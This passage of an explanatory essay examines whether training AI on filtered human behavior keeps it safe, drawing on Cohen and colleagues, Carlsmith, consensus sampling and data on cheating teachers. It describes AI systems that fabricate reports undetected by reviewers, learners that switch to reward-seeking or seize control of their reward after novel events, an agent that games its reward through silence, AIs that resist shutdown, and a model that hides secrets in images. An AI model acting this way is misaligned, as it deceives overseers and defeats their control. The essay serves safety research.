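Filtering out mistakes can also make a system harder to supervise than people, because it can remove the signs that overseers look for. Say half of all fabricated reports contain sums that don't add up, and reviewers check the sources only when they see such a mistake. An author who fabricates every report gets caught after two reports on average. If a filter has removed every example with bad sums, a system that fabricates reports will get the sums right, and the reviewers will never catch it.

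Conjecture has since put less weight on human-likeness. By July 2023 it was promising that developers would know what a system would do and why, which would leave misuse by people as the main danger. Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, describe the aim as "cognitive software", which would carry out the kind of instructions a manager could write on a sheet of paper for an intern.

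Leahy and Alfour still use people as the measure of which tasks the software should do, but they base its predictability on how well engineers understand it. They compare current AI development to working on the codebase of an old Oracle database, which a former employee says nobody fully understands. Changing one line means running millions of tests. Leahy and Alfour think AI development is worse, because developers can't test the parts of a neural network separately. Their examples of safe engineering are airplanes and nuclear reactors, which don't resemble people.

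Conjecture's other articles from that December teach readers to build small games and apps with its own tool, Tactics. A personal newsletter, gcoleman86's *The Man Who Built AI Says It Could Kill Us All*, reports that Conjecture co-founder Connor Leahy left in March 2026 for ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI.

The argument from oversight needs neither reading if developers can predict a system's behavior because they understand how it works. But no developer understands a large neural network the way an engineer understands an airplane, and until someone does, resemblance to people is one of the few grounds for predicting what the network will do.

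### Rare disasters stay rare

People very seldom do the most destructive things that they are able to do. If an imitator does them about as seldom, the argument runs, disasters will remain rare. Suppose people commit some disastrous act D with probability h(D) per action. A system with a ratio cap of k that takes N actions then commits it, on average, at most

k × N × h(D)

times. If people do it once in a trillion actions, a system that keeps the top 1% of behavior and takes 10 billion actions will do it at most once on average. An exact imitator would do it 0.01 times on average.

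The support reading gives no protection, since it would let the system commit the act all 10 billion times. The typicality reading protects only if the system matches how often people commit even the rarest acts. A system that commits the act once in 1,000 actions and otherwise behaves exactly like people is nearly impossible to distinguish from a person by a single action, but over 10 billion actions it commits the act 10 million times. Limits on KL divergence leave a similar gap. Cohen and colleagues show that keeping a reinforcement learner close in KL divergence to a predictive model of a trusted person does not protect reliably.

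So the argument needs the ratio cap. This is stricter than ordinary typicality in that it covers every act, however rare, but looser in that the system can do good things 100 times as often as people do.

The safety argument also needs a limit on how many actions AI systems take. If they come to take 1,000 times as many actions as people, they will cause 1,000 times as many disasters, even if they imitate people exactly.

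h(D) is the hardest quantity to find. Roughly 100 billion people have lived, and none has taken total control of humanity. If each person had a 3 in 100 billion chance of doing so, the probability of no takeovers so far would be only 5%, so the true chance per life is probably lower. With a ratio cap of 100, a billion simulated lifetimes would then produce at most three takeovers on average.

That is a weak guarantee, and Barnett's objection weakens it further, since almost none of those people had the opportunity. Estimates are easier for acts that many people could commit but few do, such as arson. These estimates depend on how many people are dangerous and on whether the people a developer selects are more dangerous than the rest.

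### Does safety require human-likeness at all?

All these arguments treat resemblance to people as a source of safety. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how much resemblance safety requires. He is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In Carlsmith's summary, they argue that current methods will produce AIs with a mix of strange drives that happened to earn high ratings in training, that the world such AIs most want would be worthless to people, and that a superintelligent AI could bring that world about.

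Carlsmith thinks it plausible that AIs will have strange drives, but he objects that the argument assumes an AI that pursues its own long-term goals as hard as it can, which would be dangerous even if its goals were only slightly wrong. He thinks developers should instead aim for AIs that follow instructions safely and refuse opportunities to seize power. Such an AI has to behave acceptably in the dangerous situations it actually meets, but strange behavior elsewhere matters much less.

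He compares this with image recognition. Programs that recognize cats sometimes fail on specially altered pictures that would fool no human, so they evidently don't recognize cats the way people do. They are still reliable enough for many uses, including on pictures unlike those they were trained on.

His other example is an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Suppose the concepts differ in 1,000 of a million situations, including the only two where a lie would be catastrophic. If the AI tells the truth in those two, it is safe in the way that matters, whatever it does in the other 998. An AI that agreed with honest people everywhere except in those two situations would be much more typical but much more dangerous.

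Human-likeness isn't sufficient either. In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith, who now works at the AI company Anthropic, pointed out that people don't let others shut them down and don't like others rewriting their values. He also thought it would be bad for a human to become an all-powerful dictator. He added that an AI's situation would be very abnormal for any human, so ordinary human behavior might be a poor guide to how a human-like AI would react.

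Conjecture is more hopeful and calls people roughly "corrigible", meaning open to correction. Its evidence is that employers can pay workers to do many kinds of tasks and that people work very hard at arbitrary goals, such as finishing a video game as fast as possible. These examples show that people will take on new goals, but not that they would let someone else switch them off. An exact imitator of people who would resist being switched off would resist too.

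A developer who wants an AI that accepts shutdown may therefore have to move away from typical behavior. If 2% of people would step aside gracefully when told that a replacement was ready, an AI trained only on them would usually respond in a way that is rare among humans. It would not be human-bounded under the typicality reading, but it may be safer than an exact imitator.

Carlsmith acknowledges that strangeness makes an AI's behavior harder to predict, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that have strange drives and are smarter than people. He also thinks that even an AI with perfect human virtues may refuse to lie but look for other ways to take power if it pursues a long-term goal. Any single prohibition helps less when there are more of these other ways.

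Selection makes this worse. A listener at the talk objected that image programs only recognize what they see, while a powerful AI will search many options for the best one, and the search may lead to exactly the cases where its concepts differ from people's. Carlsmith accepted this as a reason for concern. In the schmonesty example, the concepts differ in 0.1% of situations. If those are also the most profitable situations, because schmonesty permits a lucrative half-truth in them, then keeping the top 0.1% by profit selects only situations where the concepts differ.

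He hopes to avoid the problem by using AIs that treat honesty as a rule against certain actions and don't try to be as honest as possible. For training data, this is the difference between removing the bad examples and keeping only the best. If one report in 1,000 is fabricated and someone can recognize it, removing it makes every other kind of report only 0.1% more common. Keeping only the ten best reports makes reports like those 100 times as common.

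Carlsmith's case weakens the idea that safety depends on human-likeness, but it relies on testing how AIs behave in new situations. He regards human-like reasoning as one source of confidence among several. The less a developer can learn from tests, the more it has to rely on the AI's resemblance to people, and the more it matters which reading is true.

| Reason for expecting safety | Is the support reading enough? | Is the typicality reading enough? | What filtering does |
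|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has ever taken total control | Only if the chance is exactly zero | Only while the system is no more able than people | Adds no act that people never commit, but may favor ambition |
| Few people would accept extinction | No | Yes | Can multiply acceptance up to the ratio cap |
| People can't overpower humanity | Yes, counting what a person could do on purpose | Yes, with a lower ceiling | Raises the system toward the best people, possibly in every skill at once |
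| Institutions can handle human failures | No | Yes, if copies fail independently | Changes failure rates and can hide warning signs |
| People rarely cause disasters | No | Only if it covers the rarest acts | Keeps disasters rare if the ratio cap and the number of actions are small enough |
| The system follows instructions safely | No | No, since typical people resist shutdown | Helps if it removes bad acts, and can hurt if it keeps whatever scores best |

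## What if the system only has an estimate of what humans do?

Both readings of "human-bounded", and the ratio cap, compare a system with real people, but the system has only a model of them, learned from a finite record. Let m(a | s) be the probability that this model gives to an action, and h(a | s) the true human probability. A developer who filters or constrains an imitator controls how far π moves from m. How far π ends up from h also depends on how well m matches h, and the match is worst for acts missing from the record.

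Suppose 1,000 people each write a report and none of them fabricates, because nobody in this population ever would. These reports don't prove that h(fabricated) is zero, since a population that fabricates one report in 5,000 would also produce 1,000 honest reports 82% of the time. If the learner starts by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, its estimate after 1,000 honest reports is 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. The model's support then includes fabrication, although the human support doesn't. If the developer keeps the top 1% of the model's outputs and the scorer can't detect fabrication, up to 10% of the reports kept will be fabricated. This stays within a ratio cap of 100 relative to the model, but the ratio relative to real people is infinite.

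That learner had 1,000 relevant records, but in a new situation it has none. A model trained on clerks who telephone suppliers before paying has little basis for predicting what they would do if a manager appeared on a video call and demanded immediate payment. It therefore spreads its probability over several responses, including some that no clerk would choose. Training does little to prevent this, because the penalty for assigning a little probability to things people didn't do is mild.

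### Why a limit relative to the model can fail

Developers often penalize a reinforcement learner for its KL divergence from an imitator, hoping that it won't do anything a person they trust wouldn't do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues object that the penalty only measures the distance to a model of that person.

KL divergences don't add up the way ordinary distances do. If a house is within a mile of the school and the school is within a mile of the station, the house is within two miles of the station. Cohen and colleagues prove that KL divergence gives no such guarantee, using a trusted coin that never lands heads and two identical coins that occasionally do. The same thing happens with a clerk who never pays without telephoning, a model that gives paying without telephoning a probability of 0.5%, and a system that copies the model exactly. The system's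 divergence from the model is 0, and the clerk's divergence from the model is −log 0.995, or about 0.005. But the system's divergence from the clerk is infinite, because the system sometimes pays without telephoning and the clerk never does.

The infinity exaggerates the harm here, since the system pays blind only once in 200 times. The danger grows when paying blind earns the system a reward, because training can then make it more frequent.

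### Reward-seeking after something new happens

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about how much more a system can do when its KL limit is raised. The theorem concerns an ideal learner that considers many candidate models of the trusted people, weights each by how well it has predicted their behavior so far, and predicts with the weighted average. The candidates are all possible computer programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight. This is Solomonoff induction. No computer can run it exactly, but it is a standard ideal of careful and open-minded prediction.

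One candidate might be "the clerk always telephones before paying". Another might be "the clerk always telephones before paying until January 1, 2030, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward". The two make identical predictions for every record up to the end of 2029, so data from before 2030 can't favor either one. The second starts with less weight only because it is longer. If the added clause takes 20 bits, the second starts with about a millionth of the first's weight, and that ratio stays the same until 2030.

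Every candidate has a twin of this kind. When the date comes, the twins together hold at least about a millionth of the total weight, and all of them predict reward-seeking. The learned model therefore gives reward-seeking a probability of at least one in a million. If a system switches to reward-seeking permanently, its KL divergence from the model is at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, over the rest of its life. Over a million later actions, that is an average of at most 0.00002 bits per action.

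The theorem replaces the date with any event E that has never happened before. Let K(·) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. When E first occurs, for any target score v below the best achievable, some policy scores above v with a KL divergence from the model, in bits, of less than

K(U) + K(E) + K(v·m) + d,

where U is the rule that scores the system's history, m is here the probability that the model gave to everything that had happened so far, and d is a small constant. If U just adds up rewards, K(U) is tiny. Cohen and colleagues admit that the third term is harder to interpret. The bound is tightest when E is simple to describe.

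The theorem only states that such a policy exists, but a system that finds the best policy within the limit must score at least as well. Cohen and colleagues worry about settings where the only way to get nearly maximal reward forever is to seize control of whatever assigns it. There, a limit of this size doesn't rule this out, even if none of the trusted people would ever attempt it. The system can also imitate people perfectly until E occurs, which uses none of its allowance, and then use it all at once.

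As with other rare acts, a ratio cap works better than a KL limit if it covers the system's whole lifetime and not just single outputs. A limit on total variation distance works worse than either. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even when the model of the trusted person is perfect.

### Why more data helps so slowly

The bound does not include the size of the training record. More data helps only because more of the simple events have then occurred, so the events that are still unprecedented take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

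The proof uses the step number. The event "step number T has arrived" first happens at step T, and however long the record is, some later step number has a short description. After a million steps, 10^7 is still to come, and after a billion, so is 10^10, whose description is only one digit longer. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new thing that happened to a person last month with the simplest new thing in the person's second month of life. They also note that self-driving cars keep meeting road conditions that are absent from enormous datasets.

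The clock argument has a gap in practice, since a system that runs for two billion steps never reaches step 10^10. The result matters to the extent that simple new events occur while the system is running. They probably do for a system that deals with the open world, and less often for one that sorts invoices.

### The silent teacher

To test whether something similar happens in real models, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent on top of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that they described as nearly state of the art but is now several generations old. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified base model wrote a student's. A small sentiment classifier rated each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

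The unmodified model also served as the imitator that the agent had to stay near. The usual method adds a fixed penalty per token, but the researchers couldn't tune it. Either the agent found a high-reward strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so large that the agent never learned anything. They instead built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. They ran three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it had learned to get much less reward than the others.

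With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. If the teacher is silent, the student tends to fall silent too, and an empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5. Empty replies are short, so many of them fit into 256 tokens, and the agent fit in more by switching from double to single line spacing. It used most of its 20 nats in the first few turns. Staying silent afterwards used almost none, because the base model assigns a high probability to a silent conversation staying silent. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent moved toward the same pattern but didn't have enough nats to adopt it fully.

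When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. It chose the 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent 82% of the time. The researchers then doubled the conversation to 512 tokens with the same total KL budget, which halved the budget per token. Silence still made up about the same share of the 10-nat agent's turns, and a larger share of the 20-nat agent's. The researchers advise developers to monitor a conversation's total KL divergence instead of the average per token.

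They also argue that the agents moved further from people than from the model. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and they doubt that a teacher keeps saying nothing to a student who says things like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real conversations. This is a guess, since they didn't count such conversations in the training data, and web text contains many broken transcripts. The experiment also doesn't test one step of the theory. The theorem relies on reward-seeking being simple, whereas silence is a simple pattern that happened to score well under this reward.

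A current model might do better on this test, because a better predictor might give mutual silence a lower probability, or worse, because a better optimizer might find simple, relatively probable patterns that the Mixtral agent missed.

### Taking the lowest plausible probability

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to use a different imitator, taken from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). This imitator keeps learning while it works, and it too weights many candidate models of the demonstrator. At each step it counts a model as plausible if the model's weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all the models that are at least as likely as it is. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the human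 to choose.

Suppose three models of the clerks are still plausible.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoice: telephone first | 97% | 95% | 96% | 95% |
| Ordinary invoice: pay at once | 3% | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Ordinary invoice: ask the clerk | – | – | – | 2% |
| Manager on video: telephone first | 90% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Manager on video: pay at once | 10% | 80% | 40% | 10% |
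| Manager on video: ask the clerk | – | – | – | 70% |

The models agree about ordinary invoices, so the imitator handles nearly all of them alone. They disagree about the video call, so it usually asks.

If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action more than its true human probability when it acts alone. It asks the human with probability θ, and the human then takes action a with probability h(a). The action's total probability is therefore at most (1 + θ)·h(a), or 1 + θ times its probability under the real person. This limit approaches 1 as the imitator asks less. If the imitator asks 1% of the time at each of 100 steps, any full sequence of actions is at most about 2.7 times as likely as it would be under the real person.

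Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true demonstrator stays among the plausible models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. They also prove that the expected sum of the cubed asking probabilities over all time is finite, so asking becomes rare. Their final theorem gives an upper limit on the probability of a bad event with the imitator acting, if the event would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout. This limit goes to zero as the event's probability under the demonstrator does. For this theorem, they assume that the world reacts the same way whether a person or the machine picked the action.

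In the paper's toy example, the demonstrator is a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients. For each request she sets four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and she says yes to each with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. There are 12 of these probabilities, each with three possible values, so there are 3^12, or 531,441, possible demonstrators. A client quits after getting clear evidence that the choices don't follow the right probabilities. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. About 12,000 of the steps in a run brought a request, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of the choices. It stayed cautious for a long time. After 1,000 steps in one run, the plausible models still assigned one recommendation probabilities ranging from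 11% to 44%, and the imitator used 11%.

The theorems are far looser than this result. The experiment used an α of 10^-14. If all 531,441 models start with equal weight, the chance of ever losing the true one is at most about 5 in a billion. But the theorem on asking then gives a limit of about 2 × 10^50, which is too high to be informative for a run of 32,768 steps. The limit on the probability of a bad event falls below 100% only if the travel agent would cause that event with a probability under about e^(−6 × 10^19). The limit is zero for acts that the demonstrator would never commit, so the guarantee is meaningful there. Protection against rare acts comes from the cap at each step, so it depends on how often the imitator actually asks.

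### "Wouldn't" and "mightn't"

Cohen and colleagues describe their proposal as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Suppose 99 plausible models of a person give some act a probability of 50%, and one model gives it zero. An ordinary learner that weights the models equally averages these to 49.5% and permits the act. The cautious imitator uses the lowest estimate, zero, so it asks for help instead of acting.

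A KL limit is meant to express something close to the typicality reading, since it keeps frequencies near human ones. But when the limit is measured against a learned model and is large enough to allow a switch of behavior, it forbids only actions to which the model gives zero probability. That is the support reading with an estimated support that is too wide, and it amounts to "don't do anything you know I would never do". The "mightn't" rule also expresses the support reading, but its estimated support is too narrow, because the system avoids every act that might be one the person would never do.

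On its own, the cautious imitator also satisfies the typicality reading, because its frequencies approach the demonstrator's. Cohen and colleagues want to add a reinforcement learner on top, with a KL limit measured from the cautious imitator. That imitator never gives an action more probability than the real person does, so any system within a given KL divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of the person. This avoids the problem in the coin example. The reinforcement learner can still make a person's rare acts more common, within the limit, so it satisfies the support reading but only part of the typicality reading.

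### What the caution costs

The human has to remain available, because the theorem lets the imitator keep asking forever as long as it asks less and less often. If it asked with probability 1/√t at step t, the cubes of those probabilities would have a finite sum, yet it would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps and never stop. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest letting the system watch the human for a while before it starts, which in most cases would quickly rule out many wrong models.

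Cohen and colleagues also require the true demonstrator to be among the candidate models, which they call infeasible in many real settings. The right choice of α depends on the true demonstrator's starting weight, which is unknown. The version with simple programs is computable in principle, but nobody could run it at a useful scale. They had no practical approximation to test and call for a major industry effort to build one. Training several networks and using them as the plausible models might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because every network might miss the same possibility.

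Readers in a forum discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper raised a different objection. One wrote that the plan works until somebody wants the AI to do something that the person it imitates couldn't. A person can sensibly reward an AI for curing malaria even if some of the steps make no sense as things that person might do. Another reader replied that rewards can't always be extended to new situations either, which is the same worry that motivates the paper. Cohen and colleagues expect their approach to give decent superhuman performance without catastrophe, and they accept that it would give up some of the benefit of a stronger system.

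### Later designs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, try to keep more of that benefit with an agent that maximizes reward nearly all the time. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent assumes they could be as low as −L, where L is large. It has learned to expect good rewards in familiar situations, but it can't rule out −L in new ones. When its expected reward falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of a permanent −L is enough to trigger the handover.

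The reward-maximizing part of the agent provably never causes an event of low complexity before a mentor has caused it, provided L is large enough. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the L required. Once mentors have caused the event enough times, the theorem no longer restrains the agent from causing it, and it doesn't limit how often the agent may do so. So the guarantee fits the support reading, under which "human-bounded" means possible human behavior. If mentors sometimes fabricate reports, the agent may come to fabricate every report.

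The agent also lets mentors act at random times so that it can learn from them. A related earlier design, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, likewise matches its mentor while asking less and less, but the paper doesn't state a rate. Ebtekar and Cohen give a schedule, which is slow. With a discount factor of 0.99, mentors would still be acting about 70% of the time after a million steps, and about 4% after a trillion. The agent is also not computable, it avoids good novelties along with bad ones, and it might build a successor that lacks its constraints. Ebtekar and Cohen write that experiments will have to show whether the balance of safety and performance can suit real tasks.

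*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that already runs on real models. It combines several models, some of which may be unsafe, when the developer doesn't know which ones. The developer states how many, s, are safe. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all of them. If it accepts nothing in R tries, it gives no answer. Suppose one of three models has hidden a secret in an image and gives that image a probability of 10%, while the other two give it 0.001%. With s = 2, the algorithm accepts the image about 3 in every 10,000 times it is drawn.

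With R tries, the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models, under any definition of "unsafe". Kalai and colleagues tested the method on artificial distributions and on image generation. Language models are harder because even harmless ones may overlap very little, and then the algorithm mostly abstains. The overlap is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give an output, summed over all possible outputs. If the overlap is 0.3, all ten of ten tries fail 3% of the time, but if it is 0.001, they all fail 99% of the time.

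With s = 1, the rule uses the lowest probability that any model in the group gives, as the cautious imitator does. But the models estimate one another's outputs without anyone asking a person. If several companies train on much the same web text, their models may make the same wrong prediction about what people would do in a new situation, and the algorithm would then accept it.

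## Are exceptional people more or less trustworthy than typical ones?

A developer who filters a model of human behavior for high scores needs to know whether the people who score best behave better or worse than everyone else, even if the model is perfect.

People can be exceptional in ability, measured success or character. In a firm with 1,000 sales agents, a few understand the products and customers far better than their colleagues, and a few bring in the most money. A few would never lie to a customer, and a few others would lie whenever they gained from it. These groups overlap only partly. An able agent may sell little because of a bad territory, and a mediocre one may top the sales table by promising refunds that the firm won't pay.

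A developer who trains an imitator on the best sales agents usually has only sales figures to identify them, and so selects for measured success. This selection changes how honest the imitator is if able people tend to be more or less honest than others, or if lying itself raises sales. The second effect can be much larger than the first.

### What a weak correlation does in the tail

If skill and trustworthiness are both normally distributed with a correlation of −0.1, skilled people are very slightly less trustworthy on average. Skill then accounts for only 1% of the variation in trustworthiness, and nobody would notice the pattern among their colleagues.

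Measured in standard deviations from the average, a person's expected trustworthiness is −0.1 times their skill. The top 1% by skill are on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in skill, so they are on average 0.27 below it in trustworthiness. This shift is small, but it has a larger effect at the extreme. Among the top 1% by skill, 0.30% are at least three standard deviations below average in trustworthiness, compared with about 0.13% of the whole population.

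| Correlation of skill with trustworthiness | Average trustworthiness of the top 1% by skill | Share at least three standard deviations below average |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.80 | 1.1% |
| −0.1 | −0.27 | 0.30% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.13% |
| +0.1 | +0.27 | 0.05% |
| +0.3 | +0.80 | 0.004% |

With a correlation of −0.1, people four standard deviations below average in character become 2.8 times as common, and people five below become 3.5 times as common. All these multipliers are far below the ratio cap of 100, because skill and character are only weakly correlated in this example. Keeping only the top 0.01% by skill raises the cap to 10,000, but the share of people at least three standard deviations below average rises to only 0.44%.

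The direction of the correlation matters as much as its size, since a correlation of +0.1 makes the least trustworthy people less than half as common. The calculation also assumes that a pattern found among ordinary people also holds at the extremes, and few studies include enough extreme people to check this.

### Intelligence and dark traits

Psychologists have no single scale for trustworthiness, but they have studied traits that suggest a lack of it. The "dark triad" consists of psychopathy (callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt), Machiavellianism (cold, self-serving manipulation of others) and narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance). A 2013 meta-analysis by O'Boyle and colleagues found no link between these traits and intelligence.

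*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* repeated the analysis with 143 studies. Psychopathy had a correlation of −0.075 with intelligence, based on 34,253 people. Machiavellianism and narcissism had correlations of about +0.02, indistinguishable from zero, based on only 1,901 and 2,634 people. The negative link came from the impulsive and criminal side of psychopathy. The manipulative side, which includes charm and grandiosity, was unrelated to intelligence.

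If the correlation of −0.075 held throughout the population, the top 1% by intelligence would contain about half the usual share of people who are three standard deviations above average in psychopathy. But the size of the correlation is uncertain. In the meta-analysis's pooled raw data from seven studies, covering 966 people, it was −0.32, which would make such people about 50 times rarer in the top 1% than in the whole population. Those participants averaged 25 out of 40 on the standard psychopathy checklist, not far below the usual cutoff of 30, so they are a poor guide to the general population.

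Most of the psychopathy studies relied on that checklist, which researchers seldom use outside prisons and similar settings, so the data include few clever manipulators who never get caught. If many such people exist, the real link between intelligence and psychopathy is less favorable to intelligent people than the estimate of −0.075.

Other evidence also favors able people. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* cites research linking crime, impulsiveness and aggression to lower intelligence. *Cold hearts and dark minds*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that people with more psychopathic traits tend to be worse at understanding what others feel (a correlation of −0.23 across 11 studies), contrary to the popular image of psychopaths as expert readers of people. The correlation for Machiavellianism was weaker, at −0.09.

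However, the research that *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* cites found no relation between cognitive ability and honesty-humility, a personality trait that covers sincerity, fairness and modesty. Low honesty-humility best summarizes what the three dark traits have in common. There is also some evidence that able people are less trustworthy. *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress*, an eye-tracking study, cites a later meta-analysis by Stanek and Ones that linked Machiavellianism to higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

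Able people may be better at foreseeing the consequences of dishonesty, which would explain why they commit fewer crimes without being more honest. A supplier who cheats a customer out of $1,000 and then loses orders worth $300 a month has made a bad bargain, so someone who thinks ahead will cooperate even if they are no more honest. If this explains much of the difference, the difference disappears when the deal happens once and nobody will find out. An AI that imitates able people would then behave well in ordinary business but no better than anyone else when it could cheat in secret.

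### Are successful people more psychopathic?

Estimates of how common psychopathy is depend heavily on how researchers measure it. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 samples totaling 11,497 adults and estimated a rate of 4.5%, with individual samples ranging from 0 to 21%. The rate was 1.2% in studies that used the standard checklist or a version of it, in which a trained rater scores an interview and, in the full version, the person's records. It was 5.4% in studies that used other measures, mostly self-report questionnaires.

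The checklist comes from prisons, and its items include juvenile delinquency and breaking parole, so it tends to miss callous people who stay within the law. With questionnaires, the measured rate depends partly on the cutoff. Many report scores on a scale where the reference population averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. One of the studies counted everyone at 65 or above, and another counted everyone above 70. If scores follow a normal curve, 6.7% of the reference population pass the first cutoff and 2.3% pass the second, so the choice of cutoff alone nearly triples the rate. A later study, *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022), applied six definitions to 682 adults and found consistently low rates.

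In the 2021 analysis, the rate of psychopathy was 1.9% in samples from the general community, 8.1% among university students and 12.9% in samples from companies and professional organizations. Taken at face value, these rates imply that a developer who recruited demonstrators from such organizations would get nearly seven times as many psychopaths as one who recruited the same number of people from the community.

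The 12.9% figure comes from three studies with 668 people in total, and its confidence interval runs from 3.2% to 24.7%. The studies covered American managers and executives, Australian purchasing professionals, and the staff of an Australian advertising agency, almost half of whom were low-level employees. Each study used a different measure. Sanz-García and colleagues still found a gap between organizations and other samples after adjusting for whether a study used the checklist, but that adjustment can't correct for different cutoffs among the questionnaires. The people studied were also not especially exceptional, so the comparison is better evidence about occupations than about the top 1% of anything.

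*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019), a meta-analysis of 92 samples, looked at success more directly. People with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders, but slightly less effective as leaders. They were also worse at transformational leadership, which means inspiring and developing the people they led. A filter that picks whoever rises to the top would therefore slightly favor psychopathic tendencies, while a filter that picks the most effective leaders would slightly disfavor them. Among men, however, psychopathic tendencies went with slightly higher effectiveness, so the second filter might not screen out those tendencies in men.

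Landay and colleagues concluded that concern about psychopathic leaders may be overblown. If "weakly" means a correlation of about 0.1, the calculation above suggests that the most psychopathic people would be two or three times as common among the top 1% of climbers as in the population. Landay and colleagues also found that the relationships were slightly curved. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms suggested that there may be a best level of psychopathic tendencies, since boldness helps a leader make hard decisions but recklessness and nastiness do not. If so, picking the most effective leaders would favor moderately bold people and exclude both extremes. They also warned that organizations don't screen out men with these tendencies at all.

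### When cheating raises the score

All these correlations are weak because personality affects success only indirectly, but cheating can raise a score directly. Suppose honest people's scores follow a normal curve, and 2% of people cheat, which adds two standard deviations to their scores. Cheaters then make up about 24% of the top 5% and about 55% of the top 1%. They are about 27 times as common in the top 1% as in the whole population, compared with the factor of two or three from a weak correlation with skill.

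In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools who cheated on standardized tests, for example by changing their students' answers. They had every answer that students in grades 3 to 7 gave on the tests from 1993 to 2000, covering more than 40,000 classrooms, counting each year separately.

They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and then grew unusually little, or fell, the next. Good teaching should produce gains that partly last, but changing students' answers teaches them nothing. They combined this evidence with suspicious answer patterns, such as a block of identical answers across many students, or a class that got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

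Suspicious answers and odd score changes can each occur by chance. The two were only weakly related among classrooms with ordinary answers, but odd score changes were far more common among classrooms with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt used the weak relationship to estimate how many of those suspicious classrooms would have odd score changes without cheating, and counted the excess as cheating. They estimated that cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year. When they shuffled students into imaginary classrooms, the method found no cheating.

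When Jacob and Levitt altered six answers for half of a class, the method detected the cheating in fewer than 60% of cases. When they simulated an excellent teacher whose students made the same gains, it wrongly flagged the teacher only 2% of the time.

Their estimates imply that, on any one test, between a fifth and just over a third of the classrooms in the top 5% for suspicious score changes had cheated. That ranking also counts poor results a year later, so if a filter used only one year's gains, a smaller share of the classrooms it picked would probably be cheats.

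Jacob and Levitt's *Catching Cheating Teachers* describes a 2002 retest of more than 100 classrooms, which shows what kinds of classrooms a filter on score gains would have selected. A few weeks after the normal test, the students took another one under conditions that prevented cheating. The table gives the average points gained since the previous spring. Typical gains across the city were 14.3 points in reading and 16.9 in mathematics. The row for classrooms picked at random combines both subjects.

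| Classrooms | Reading, normal test | Reading, retest | Mathematics, normal test | Mathematics, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely cheats with large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers but no large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains and ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Picked at random | 14.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

On the normal test, the likely cheats looked better than the best honest teachers in both subjects. On the reading retest, the likely cheats' gains were below the city's average. Some of the fall could be chance, since unusually high results tend to be followed by lower ones, but honest classrooms with large gains kept nearly all of them. A developer who trained an imitator on the teachers with the largest reading gains would have copied many whose students had learned less than average.

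Cheating was also concentrated in certain classrooms. On any one test, about 1.1% of classrooms met the strictest definition of cheating. A classroom that met it on three of the year's tests was about 60 percentage points more likely to meet it on the fourth. Teachers were therefore more like the population in which one writer always fabricates than the one in which everybody occasionally does, so it matters a great deal which people are kept.

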